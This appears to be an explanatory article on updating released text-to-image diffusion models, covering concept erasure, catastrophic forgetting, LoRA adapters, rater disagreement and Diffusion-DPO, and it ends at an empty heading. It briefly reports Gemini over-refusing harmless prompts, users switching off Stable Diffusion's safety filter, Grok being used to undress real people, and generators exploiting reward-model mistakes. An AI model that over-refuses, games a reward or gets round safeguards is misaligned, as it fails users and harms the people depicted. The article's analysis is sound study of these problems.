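# Updating the Alignment of Deployed Image Generators: Continual Learning, Modular Adapters and the Forgetting of Earlier Safeguards

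## What it means to update an image generator after release

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train one at great expense and release it. Afterwards, an artist may object to imitations, a new kind of abuse may appear, or an operator may decide to permit something it used to block. Any of these can lead to an update request, which is a single demand to change the behaviour of a model already in use.

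After releasing an image generator, developers can train it further on people's judgements of its pictures, alter its weights so that it no longer produces one particular thing, attach a small set of extra weights that they can later remove, or leave the model alone and change the filters around it. Most published experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released generators that first appeared in 2022, usually versions 1.4 to 2.1. These models are now old, and it is often unclear how far the results apply to current commercial systems.

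### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, developers take a picture, mix in a known amount of random noise, and have a neural network estimate that noise. They repeat this over an enormous collection of captioned pictures and at every noise level from faint to total. To generate a picture, the trained network starts with pure noise, estimates the noise in it, subtracts a little of it, and repeats this tens of times until a clean picture remains.

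Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the procedure out of pixels. A separate pair of networks, the autoencoder, compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and can expand such a grid into a picture again. In the first Stable Diffusion, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the compression shrinks height and width eightfold and keeps four numbers per cell. A 512 by 512 colour picture, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 grid of 16,384. The denoising network only ever works on the grid. Training minimises

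$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $z_t$ the noisy grid at step $t$, $y$ the prompt, $\tau$ the text encoder, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate under its weights $\theta$. The text encoder is a network that turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. For version 1 the developers took a ready-made encoder, CLIP, and kept it fixed. No term in the formula registers whether anybody wanted the picture or would object to it.

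The prompt steers the picture through the cross-attention layers, which sit at several depths of the denoising network. Rombach and colleagues define them as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current internal description of each location in the picture. For the prompt "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", the query matrix $W_Q$ turns each location into a query vector, while the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ turn each word into a key vector and a value vector. Query and key vectors have length $d$. The layer multiplies every query with every key to get a matching score, and the softmax converts each location's scores into positive shares that add up to one. The location then receives a mix of the words' value vectors, weighted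 by those shares. *A-STAR* (2023) shows that the shares for a word such as "cat" concentrate where the cat appears in the picture.

Cross-attention's key and value matrices multiply only the text, so a developer who edits them changes what the words "Van Gogh" contribute to a picture without touching the layers that handle shapes and textures. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared layers in Stable Diffusion while it drew cars. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word "car" being in the prompt, whereas self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another, contributed car-like features either way. An edit to cross-attention can therefore cut the link between a name and a look while leaving the model able to produce that look. Newer generators built on transformers combine text and image differently, so an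 edit designed for these matrices may have no exact counterpart there.

One more piece of machinery returns in several removal methods. In the later version 1 checkpoints the developers left out the prompt for 10 per cent of the training examples, so the network can also estimate noise with no prompt at all. At generation time the program computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\text{none}}+\alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{none}}),\qquad \alpha>1$$

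This is classifier-free guidance. It pushes the picture towards the prompt, and with the sign of the difference reversed it pushes the picture away.

### The weights and the service around them

People use "the model" to mean either the weights or the service. The weights are the numbers that training produced. The service is everything an operator runs around them, such as prompt checks, a classifier that inspects finished pictures, and account rules. A complaint about a picture can lead to a change in either. The version 1 developers expected somebody to build the service. They warn in their model card that the training set includes pornographic images and that nobody should put the model into a product without further safeguards.

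If the generator is hosted, the operator keeps the weights on its own servers and users only send prompts. The operator can swap the weights or tighten a filter, and every user gets the change with the next request. If the weights are published, the developer can issue a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored sexual images, but Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public. They cite a tutorial for doing this, advertised as taking five seconds. Stability AI released version 2.0, which it had trained on filtered data, in November 2022, but Gandikota and colleagues were still running most of their experiments on version 1.4 the following spring.

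They propose removing the unwanted concept from the weights before distribution, so that there is no filter to switch off. This helps protect copies that have not yet been distributed, though later work on concepts that return after fine-tuning suggests the protection is less permanent than they claimed.

### Three demands on every update

Aligning an image generator means making its outputs follow users' requests and the rules set by its operator or society. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment similarly and treats safety as the part concerned with preventing harm. The field is small. Liu, Shao and colleagues counted publications in January 2026 for the current version of their survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), and found that 6.5 per cent of alignment studies dealt with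 diffusion models and the rest with language models.

Most of that work aligns a model once. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ask what happens when requests keep coming, and set three requirements for a series of removals. In slightly wider terms, which also cover new permissions and new preferences, an update succeeds if

- the new behaviour takes hold,
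- earlier alignment survives, and
- unrelated abilities survive.

Suppose a model must drop Van Gogh's style, and some months later a second artist's, and must go on drawing cats throughout. (Lee and colleagues use Van Gogh, a cartoon style and a cat.) The right results look like this:

| Prompt | Original model | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat in Van Gogh's style | Cat, his style | Cat, not his style | Cat, not his style |
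| A cat in the second artist's style | Cat, her style | Cat, her style | Cat, not her style |
| A photograph of a cat | Cat | Cat | Cat |

If Van Gogh's brushwork comes back after the second update, earlier alignment has failed. If the photograph turns to mush, the update has destroyed an unrelated ability. Lee and colleagues write the target with an image classifier $F$. Let $G_n(q)$ be the picture that the model draws for prompt $q$ after $n$ removals, and let $c$ be a concept that the prompt names:

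$$F(G_n(q))\neq c \ \text{ if } c\in\{c_1,\dots,c_n\},\qquad F(G_n(q))=c \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A model that generates grey fog for every prompt would score perfectly on concept removal. A removal score therefore means very little without a score for how well the model still generates the concepts it was meant to keep.

### Why developers don't simply train again

The simplest way to meet all three demands is to delete the offending pictures from the training set and retrain from scratch. The usual objection is the computing time, about 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2. Lee and colleagues credit that figure to Gandikota and colleagues, who cite the model card of version 1.4. The developers' own cards suggest that this confuses two versions. CompVis lists 150,000 hours on A100 processors for version 1, while Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 for version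 2. The emissions section of the newer card still has "Stable Diffusion v1" in its heading, but this is presumably a leftover, since both the hours and the emissions differ from those on the older card. So 200,000 is the better figure for version 2. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids the problem by attributing the 150,000 hours only to "a version" of the model.

Both cards describe a cluster of 256 processors. On that hardware, 150,000 hours come to about 24 days and 200,000 to about 33. A large company can do that once, but not sensibly for every complaint, and at 33 days per run a developer with one request a month would fall steadily behind. Editing the existing model takes far less training. Gandikota and colleagues removed a concept from version 1.4 with 1,000 training steps on one example each, while the base version 2 model took 1.4 million steps with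 2,048 examples each.

Retraining has also had disappointing results. Gandikota and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark designed to elicit inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on data filtered to remove explicit material. It is uncertain how much of the reduction came from the filtering, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder and the detector raises false alarms. Users also complained that version 2.0 produced worse images. Nobody could easily test whether the filtering was the cause, because a controlled comparison would have required another training run of the same size.

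### Catastrophic forgetting

So developers start from the existing weights and train a little more. But the same weights serve many purposes. Some of those that produce Van Gogh's brushwork also help produce Monet's, and perhaps the fur of cats. Each training step moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current examples. If those examples concern only the second artist, damage to the earlier ban or to the model's ability to draw cats doesn't show up in the loss, so training doesn't correct it. Losing earlier learned behaviour in this way is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can affect any safeguard that came from training.

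Lee and colleagues tied this to parameter drift, the distance between the updated weights and the original ones. They worked with a Stable Diffusion checkpoint fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object, and removed twelve concepts one after another. Drift grew sharply with each removal. When they instead went back to the original weights each time and removed all the requested concepts together, drift stayed nearly constant and the model kept far more of its abilities. They explain the link with a second-order approximation:

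$$|L(\theta')-L(\theta_0)|\le \lVert\nabla L(\theta_0)\rVert\,\lVert\theta'-\theta_0\rVert+\tfrac12\lVert H(\theta_0)\rVert\,\lVert\theta'-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

$L$ is the loss on retained concepts, $\theta_0$ and $\theta'$ are the original and updated weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which measures how sharply the loss curves. If the weights stay close to $\theta_0$, the loss on retained concepts can't increase much.

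The inequality runs in one direction only. A long move along a harmless direction may cost nothing, so drift is a warning sign and not itself the damage. There is also a catch for anyone who cares about earlier safeguards. The original weights can draw Van Gogh. Staying near them protects the cats and does nothing for the ban, and a strong enough pull back towards them would undo it. (In these experiments the removals mostly held, and the unrelated abilities collapsed.)

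Research on continual learning, which studies networks that must take on one task after another, offers three classic remedies.

A developer can penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, adds a term to the loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_i$ (here a number, not the classifier above) estimates how much the old behaviour depends on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Weights that matter little can move freely. The method depends on these estimates, which have to be computed from examples of the old behaviour. Each further update leaves fewer weights free to move.

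Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. The developer of an image generator needn't keep the original data, because the old model can generate the examples. To preserve an earlier ban, the developer must also include the banned prompts paired with acceptable pictures, such as "a cat in Van Gogh's style" with an ordinary painting of a cat. Replay doesn't directly protect behavior that the mix leaves out.

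Freezing the old weights and adding separate parameters for each new task avoids overwriting what the model has already learned. The right set of parameters must then be chosen for each prompt, and two sets that work well alone may interfere when both are active.

### LoRA

Adapters are the practical form of separate parameters: small sets of added weights that change a frozen model and come off again. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape:

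$$W'=W+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The developer chooses the rank $r$, which is a small number. A 1280 by 1280 matrix holds 1,638,400 weights. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together hold $4\times(1280+1280)=10{,}240$, or one for every 160 in the full matrix. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. An operator can store many adapter files next to one base model and load whichever it needs, or add $BA$ into $W$ permanently.

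A small adapter file can still have a large effect, because its rank limits how many independent directions the change can take but not how far it goes in each. A carelessly trained rank-4 adapter can ruin a model's images. The ability to remove an adapter can also be a drawback. On a hosted service only the operator can remove it, but anyone who has the published base weights can decline to load an adapter that restricts them.

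### The obstacles to continual alignment

Lamba and colleagues list continual alignment among the field's open problems. They ask whether developers can keep refining a diffusion model as preferences change, without training from scratch or degrading what it already does right. They identify four obstacles but include no measurements of their own for them, so the survey is best read as a statement of the problem.

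The first problem in updating an image generator is forgetting. A model tuned first for attractive pictures and then for safety may become worse at making attractive pictures. The survey proposes training on both goals together, but this is hard when the goals conflict, and harder still when the later goal didn't exist during the earlier training. Fine-tuning the whole network for every small change also takes a lot of compute, so the survey leans towards adapters and other local adjustments.

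Noisy feedback is another problem. People who use a deployed generator give plenty of indirect evidence about what they want when they edit pictures, rate them, or ask for another try. But explicit ratings are rare, and a user who asks for another try may have disliked the picture or may just want to see a second one. An update based on these signals can therefore teach the model something users didn't want.

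The last obstacle is validation. Any change can break something that used to work, and the survey calls for monitoring to catch it. The work grows with every request. After ten removals, a tester has to recheck all ten bans, including with prompts that describe the banned thing without naming it. The tester also has to check everything the model should still draw, which no one can list in full.

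## What triggers an update and how it becomes training data

An update request often begins with pictures users have already made and posted. The operator can respond quickly by turning off a feature, but training the model to address a complaint requires more preparation. Developers need a written rule, prompts and pictures that follow the rule and others that break it, a label for each picture, and a separate test set to check the result.

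### Gemini, Grok and the European ban

Google began letting its chatbot Gemini generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024 and withdrew the feature about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed the way Google tuned the feature, which ran on the Imagen 2 generator. Google wanted to avoid violent and sexual pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted a prompt such as "football players" to produce people of more than one ethnicity. But the tuning for variety also affected prompts where variety was wrong, including historical ones. Over time the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

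So half of this update request was for a looser rule. But Google's immediate step was to stop all pictures of people until it had a better version. The case also shows an earlier alignment measure affecting prompts it wasn't meant for. Raghavan doesn't explain what "tuned" involved, so the fault could have been in the weights or in instructions Google added around them.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posts its pictures directly on Musk's social network X. From late December 2025, users had it edit photographs of real women, and of some children, to undress them or put them in bikinis. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that a researcher counted roughly 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours. Five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

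On 9 January 2026, about two weeks after the wave began, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, whose payment details would in theory make offenders easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan he found this unconvincing because users can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. He added that the restriction did not meaningfully limit the model itself. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes two further measures that X announced on 14 January. Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. It would also stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such pictures are illegal. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple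 reports that the editing block wasn't working yet.

A rule that varies by jurisdiction is easiest to apply in the service around the model, because the operator knows roughly where a user is. The model itself normally receives only a prompt and perhaps a photograph.

The legal response took about eleven months. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament each added a ban to a revision of the AI Act they were already negotiating, a response that The Record, a news site, connects directly to Grok. They reached a provisional deal by early May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), and signed the text on 8 July. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images of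 identifiable people who haven't consented, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

General-purpose generators can stay on the market if they have adequate technical safeguards against such material, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The law therefore lets the provider change either the weights or the service, but the provider needs some evidence that the change works. Enforcement started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico's reporting, says that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators.

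### From a rule to examples

Two people labelling pictures to meet the demand "Stop Grok undressing people" would soon disagree about what it covers. X's January rule mentions "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The EU provision, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in full in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of a person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Most bikini pictures seem to fall outside that wording. (The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.) A developer who labels training pictures by one of these rules will mislabel many of them under the other.

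Consent is even harder to label because it isn't visible in the image. The EU provision allows an intimate image if the person's consent is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", so the same picture can be legal or illegal depending on consent. A labeller can only apply a rule about what the prompt and picture contain, so the developer has to train on a stricter rule, such as no realistic nudity of any identifiable person, or leave consent to a check in the service.

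Once there is a rule, somebody has to produce examples. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, automated nearly all of this. They began with ten categories of harm, such as violence and self-harm, and had a language model expand them into specific concepts, 810 in all. For each concept a language model wrote a prompt that asks for the harmful thing and a harmless rewrite that keeps as much of the meaning as possible. An image generator then drew both. The result, a dataset called Sage, has 44,100 pairs of pictures. The label on each pair depends on the prompt and on the rule:

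| Prompt shown in training | Rule on the concept | Preferred picture | Rejected picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrite | Banned or allowed | Harmless | Harmful |
| Harmful prompt | Banned | Harmless | Harmful |
| Harmful prompt | Allowed | Harmful | Harmless |

The pictures in a pair are matched so that they differ mainly in the concept at issue. If every harmful picture were also dark and blurry, the model might learn to avoid dark, blurry pictures. The last two rows show that the developer can loosen a rule by keeping the same pictures and reversing the labels.

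Harmless prompts help most when they are close to what the rule bans. For a ban on undressing people, these might include prompts for swimwear advertising, medical drawings and classical sculpture. If the training set contrasts nudity only with landscapes, the model may not learn to treat a statue differently from a nude photograph of a neighbour, and the update may then repeat Gemini's second fault.

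The test set needs prompts, and preferably whole concepts, that the model hasn't trained on. Lei and colleagues tested their method on SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model. At the strictest setting, an automatic classifier judged 12.4 per cent of the pictures inappropriate for harmful concepts in the training data and 35.2 per cent for harmful concepts missing from it. The unmodified model's rate on the missing concepts was 85.5 per cent. The training did generalise, but a test using only the trained concepts would not have shown that inappropriate pictures were nearly three times as common for new ones.

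### What each kind of feedback records

People can also supply the labels. The usual format in research is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two pictures for one prompt and picks the better. Lamba and colleagues describe how developers train a reward model, a network that scores pictures, to give the preferred picture the higher score. Comparisons are easier than marks out of ten because raters needn't share a scale. But a comparison only ranks the two pictures, so if both break the rule, the rater still has to prefer one, and the data contain a forbidden picture marked as better. Raters may also choose the prettier picture when the question was about safety. A developer who wants to enforce a ban should therefore ask raters separately whether each picture is acceptable.

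Likes and re-rolls (requests for another try) come from the person who wrote the prompt. In the Grok case, that person often wanted the undressing that drew the complaint, and the woman in the photograph had no say in the rating. An update trained on likes would have rewarded the undressing. Re-rolls are no better, since a user who gets a modest picture and asks again may be trying to get around the rule. These signals are useful for learning what users find attractive or faithful to the prompt, but they are almost worthless as evidence of harm to anyone else, and sometimes misleading.

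User reports can come from the people harmed, but they arrive only after somebody has published the picture and somebody else has noticed it. They also over-represent people who know how to complain, and a coordinated group can send hundreds about a picture it merely dislikes. Somebody also has to read the reports. Several women whose photographs Grok users had altered said X never answered their reports and the images stayed up, according to Nolan. Reports of abuse also don't show which harmless prompts a model refuses.

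Red-teamers try to make a generator fail, ideally before other people do. Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge, collected more than 6,000 pairs of prompts and pictures that participants had submitted as unsafe. Because participants look for failures, such collections can reveal ones that ordinary use would rarely turn up, but they can't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use. Participants also have a reason to call borderline pictures unsafe, so someone else should check the submissions.

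An AI judge can give that second opinion cheaply, but its mistakes are less scattered than a tired human rater's, because a model with a blind spot gets every picture of that kind wrong. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model from Google's Gemma family the same instructions as human raters. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the humans' averaged 0.024, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. When the prompt described the rater's gender, age and ethnicity, the correlation rose to 0.23, which is still too weak to replace human raters. Adding examples didn't help further. The model had only 4 billion parameters, though, and a large current model might do much better.

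### Whose judgement the model learns

The same study looked at how much people agree. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 637 left. Each rated about 50 of 1,000 pairs from Adversarial Nibbler on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for their own view and once for how they thought others would see it. The paper gives the number of ratings as both 35,164 and 31,980. The second fits 637 people rating about 50 pairs each, so the first probably includes the people who were removed.

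They measured agreement with a reliability coefficient due to the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement among the raters, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters' value was 0.24, so they disagreed about three quarters as much as expected by chance.

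Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose hard pictures, so this is less alarming than it would be for ordinary ones. Each pair already had six verdicts, one from the participant who submitted it and five from raters trained in a safety policy. The researchers took pairs with a three-three split first and unanimous ones last. The result therefore describes disputed cases around a rule, which are also the cases where a developer most needs labels.

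Women tended to give higher harm scores than men, with a probability of 0.55 in a random pairing, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 between Black and White raters and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest age bands, a difference that is statistically significant but negligible. The gender and ethnicity gaps shrank when raters judged how harmful others would find the picture. Narrower groups sometimes agreed more among themselves. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, compared with about 1.04 times for that age band as a whole.

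For most groups the ratio is close to 1, so knowing a rater's group does little to predict their verdict on a particular picture. These numbers support a weaker claim than that of Rastogi and colleagues, who call demographics a crucial proxy for different viewpoints.

Small differences can still change decisions, because safety reviews often use only three to five raters per picture. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged for bias between 24 and 28 pictures that the comparison panel was likely to pass, or roughly one in eighteen of the 450 bias pairs.

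The gap with existing safety reviews was larger. Rastogi and colleagues compared their diverse raters with the policy-trained raters and with the guard models LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, classifiers that check pictures against a policy. All three passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs, and all three missed many that the diverse raters considered harmful. These results call for caution because the comparison used the higher of each rater's two scores, which makes a verdict of harmful more likely. The researchers also had no demographic data on the policy-trained raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background.

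If a developer reduces the raters' scores to one majority label per picture, the model learns a firm boundary where the raters had none. Keeping the individual scores and a record of who gave them is better, because a later update may need to weight them differently.

### One rule or several

If people disagree this much, a single rule will be too strict for some and too loose for others. Lei and colleagues give the example of a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy and a parent who wants a strict filter for a child. They propose keeping one model and varying its limits by user.

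Their method turns a description of the user into a set of numbers and feeds it to the generator through an adapter. The original cross-attention layer computes its output $A_t$ from the prompt as before, and the adapter computes a second output $A_u$ from the user's numbers. The layer passes on the sum:

$$Z'=A_t+A_u$$

Training uses the Sage pairs. Each user's list of banned and allowed categories determines which picture in a pair counts as preferred. The operator stores 16 kilobytes per user, and generation takes about 6 per cent longer.

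For the main safety test, Lei and colleagues used five profiles ranging from permissive to strict. Two automatic classifiers estimated what share of the pictures generated from the prompts in Sage were inappropriate. SafetyDPO, an earlier method, trains the model to follow one rule for everyone.

| Version | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50.5% | 58.0% |
| SafetyDPO | 43.0% | 46.5% |
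| Most permissive profile | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| Strictest profile | 20.3% | 9.6% |

The profile makes a large difference on SDXL but very little on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the second-strictest profile did slightly better than the strictest. Lei and colleagues present the permissive end as relaxing over-cautious limits, yet it produced fewer flagged pictures than SafetyDPO on both models. Much of the measured benefit seems to come from stronger safety training for everyone, with personal variation adding to it.

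Lei and colleagues also checked whether pictures respected each user's own limits. On SDXL, 68.4 per cent did with their method, compared with 57.2 per cent for the best alternative, which combined SafetyDPO with a language model that rewrote the prompts. They invented the 1,000 users by sampling attributes such as age, religion and mental health, then had GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, infer what each user would want to see. The same model judged the pictures. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human experts, but the experiment can't show whether real people with those attributes want what it inferred.

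An operator may not need to guess a user's limits from personal attributes, because the user can list them. When Lei and colleagues gave version 1.5 only the personal attributes, 38.4 per cent of pictures stayed within the user's limits. With only an explicit list of banned and allowed categories, the figure was 51.2 per cent, and with both it was 64.3 per cent. Lei and colleagues recommend explicit settings over inference from demographics, because inference invites stereotyping. Inference would also require an operator to hold data on its users' religion and health.

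A shared rule is most justified when the picture can hurt someone other than the user. The women in the Grok pictures were not the users, so no setting for the user's tolerance would have protected them. Lei and colleagues accept this in principle. They exclude illegal content, copyright infringement and political content from the personal settings, and they want fixed minimum restrictions for everyone, including a ban on child sexual abuse material. A shared rule is also far easier to test, because each personal profile is in effect another version of the model to recheck after every update.

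But they let users decide about hate, harassment and propaganda, which mostly harm people other than the viewer. A user who is comfortable with harassing pictures should not be able to switch that limit off. Personal settings make more sense for gore, frightening scenes, or nudity that involves no real person, where the viewer is usually the one affected. Even these pictures can be shared with someone who has chosen a stricter setting.

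## Further training on new preferences

The most direct way to update a released model is to keep training it on pairs of pictures labelled under the new rule. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, does this without a separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for language models, to networks that estimate noise.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

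The developer makes two copies of the model, one that learns and one, the reference, that stays frozen. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred picture and a rejected one. The program adds noise to both pictures, has each copy estimate that noise, and records the four errors. It then adjusts the learning copy to lower its error on the preferred picture or raise it on the rejected one, relative to the reference's errors. Roughly speaking, the lower a model's error on a picture, the more likely it is to generate something similar.

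Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, retrace the derivation. In the notation used for ordinary diffusion training, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\text{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\right]$$

$$e^w_\theta=\lVert\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(z^w_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2$$

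The superscripts $w$ and $l$ stand for the preferred picture (the winner) and the rejected one (the loser). $\epsilon^w$ is the noise added to the winner, $z^w_t$ is the noisy winner at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt and $\tau$ is the text encoder. $e^w_\theta$ is the learning copy's error on the noisy winner, and $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's error on the same picture. The two terms marked $l$ are the corresponding errors for the loser. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs, noise levels and random noise. $\beta$ controls how closely the learning copy stays to the reference. When $\beta$ is large, even a small departure from the reference can bring the loss close to its minimum, after which further training changes the learning copy little.

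At the start the two copies are identical, the square bracket is zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose the reference has an error of 0.1000 on both pictures, and after some training the learning copy has 0.0999 on the winner and 0.1001 on the loser. The bracket is then −0.0002. With $\beta$ at 5,000 the logistic function gives 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31. ($\beta$ is so large because it has absorbed the number of noise levels and a weighting factor.)

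The loss would be the same if the errors had risen to 0.1001 on the preferred picture and 0.1003 on the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so it can improve while the model gets worse at drawing the pictures people preferred.

Reinforcement learning can start from the same comparisons, but the developer first trains a reward model on them. The generator draws new pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The usual objective is

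$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of picture $x$ for prompt $y$. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of pictures has moved from the reference model's.

Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the pictures the model draws now. Diffusion-DPO usually uses preference pairs collected before training, and He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, point out that these pairs resemble the model's own pictures less and less as it changes. But in reinforcement learning the score arrives only when the picture is finished, and Lamba and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell which of the many denoising steps caused a fault. The generator can also learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

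### Choosing the reference for a second round

In the first round the reference is simply the model before preference training. When a new norm arrives later, the developer can keep that original model as the reference or use the latest version. The choice matters because, as Li and colleagues explain, the best possible result of either kind of training is

$$p^*(x\mid y)=\frac{1}{Z(y)}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

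where $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each picture by a factor that grows with the reward. (In Diffusion-DPO nobody computes $r$, but the preferences imply one.)

A developer might introduce a norm against showing people smoking when the original model draws smokers nine times out of ten for "friends in a bar". The odds of a smoke-free picture are then 1 to 9. If the new reward multiplies those odds by nine, half the pictures will still contain smokers. Repeating the round with the original model as reference gives the same result, because the training objective hasn't changed. The developer could lower $\beta$ to shift the odds further, but that also weakens the constraint keeping the rest of the model's behavior close to the original.

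With the latest model as the reference, a second round raises the odds to 9 to 1 and a third to 81 to 1, at which point nearly 99 per cent of images are smoke-free. Each round multiplies the odds by nine, so three rounds multiply them by 729. Any unwanted side effect of the reward, such as a slight bias towards bright colours, compounds in the same way. A developer who uses the latest model as the reference therefore needs a separate check on how far the model has moved from the original.

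If the first round rewarded beauty ($r_1$) and the second rewards safety ($r_2$), the two choices lead to different targets:

$$\text{original as reference:}\quad p^*\propto p_0\,e^{r_2/\beta}$$

$$\text{latest as reference:}\quad p^*\propto p_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model. Keeping it as the reference removes beauty from the target, unless the developer adds the old preferences to the new training data. In theory, then, the latest model is the better reference for a sequence of updates.

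### Losing beauty while training for safety

The formula describes perfect training on every possible prompt, but in practice Diffusion-DPO compares the model with its reference only on the pictures in the new pairs. If the safety data contain no landscapes, neither reference stops the model from forgetting how to draw them. Poorly matched pairs can also make the model worse. For example, if the safe picture is usually the duller one, the model may learn to produce duller pictures.

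Training on both goals at once avoids some of this, but the developer has to combine beauty and safety into a single score. Lamba and colleagues warn that a model trained on a weighted sum can raise its total by improving on one goal at the expense of the other.

They also distinguish a preference from a hard constraint, which covers content that must never appear. The exponential in the formula is never zero, so any picture the reference model could draw keeps some probability, however strongly people dislike it. If a type of prompt produces a banned picture once in a hundred tries and training cuts the odds a thousandfold, a million such prompts will still produce about ten. Developers can apply this kind of loss to safety, as AlignGuard did with pairs in which one picture is safer than the other, but it makes violations rarer and can't by itself guarantee a ban.

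Very little direct evidence exists on adding safety rules over time. Lamba and colleagues discussed the risk of losing the first goal but didn't measure it. *HPSv3++* (2026) and the study by He and colleagues train image generators in stages or rounds, but they reward attractive and accurate pictures throughout. Neither adds a safety rule partway and then checks whether the earlier training survived.

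A developer could test for forgetting with a simple experiment: train a model for beauty and measure the beauty of its images, train it for safety and measure both, then repeat with a second safety rule. Until someone reports such results for a range of models, it is hard to say how serious the forgetting is.

### When the reward model falls behind

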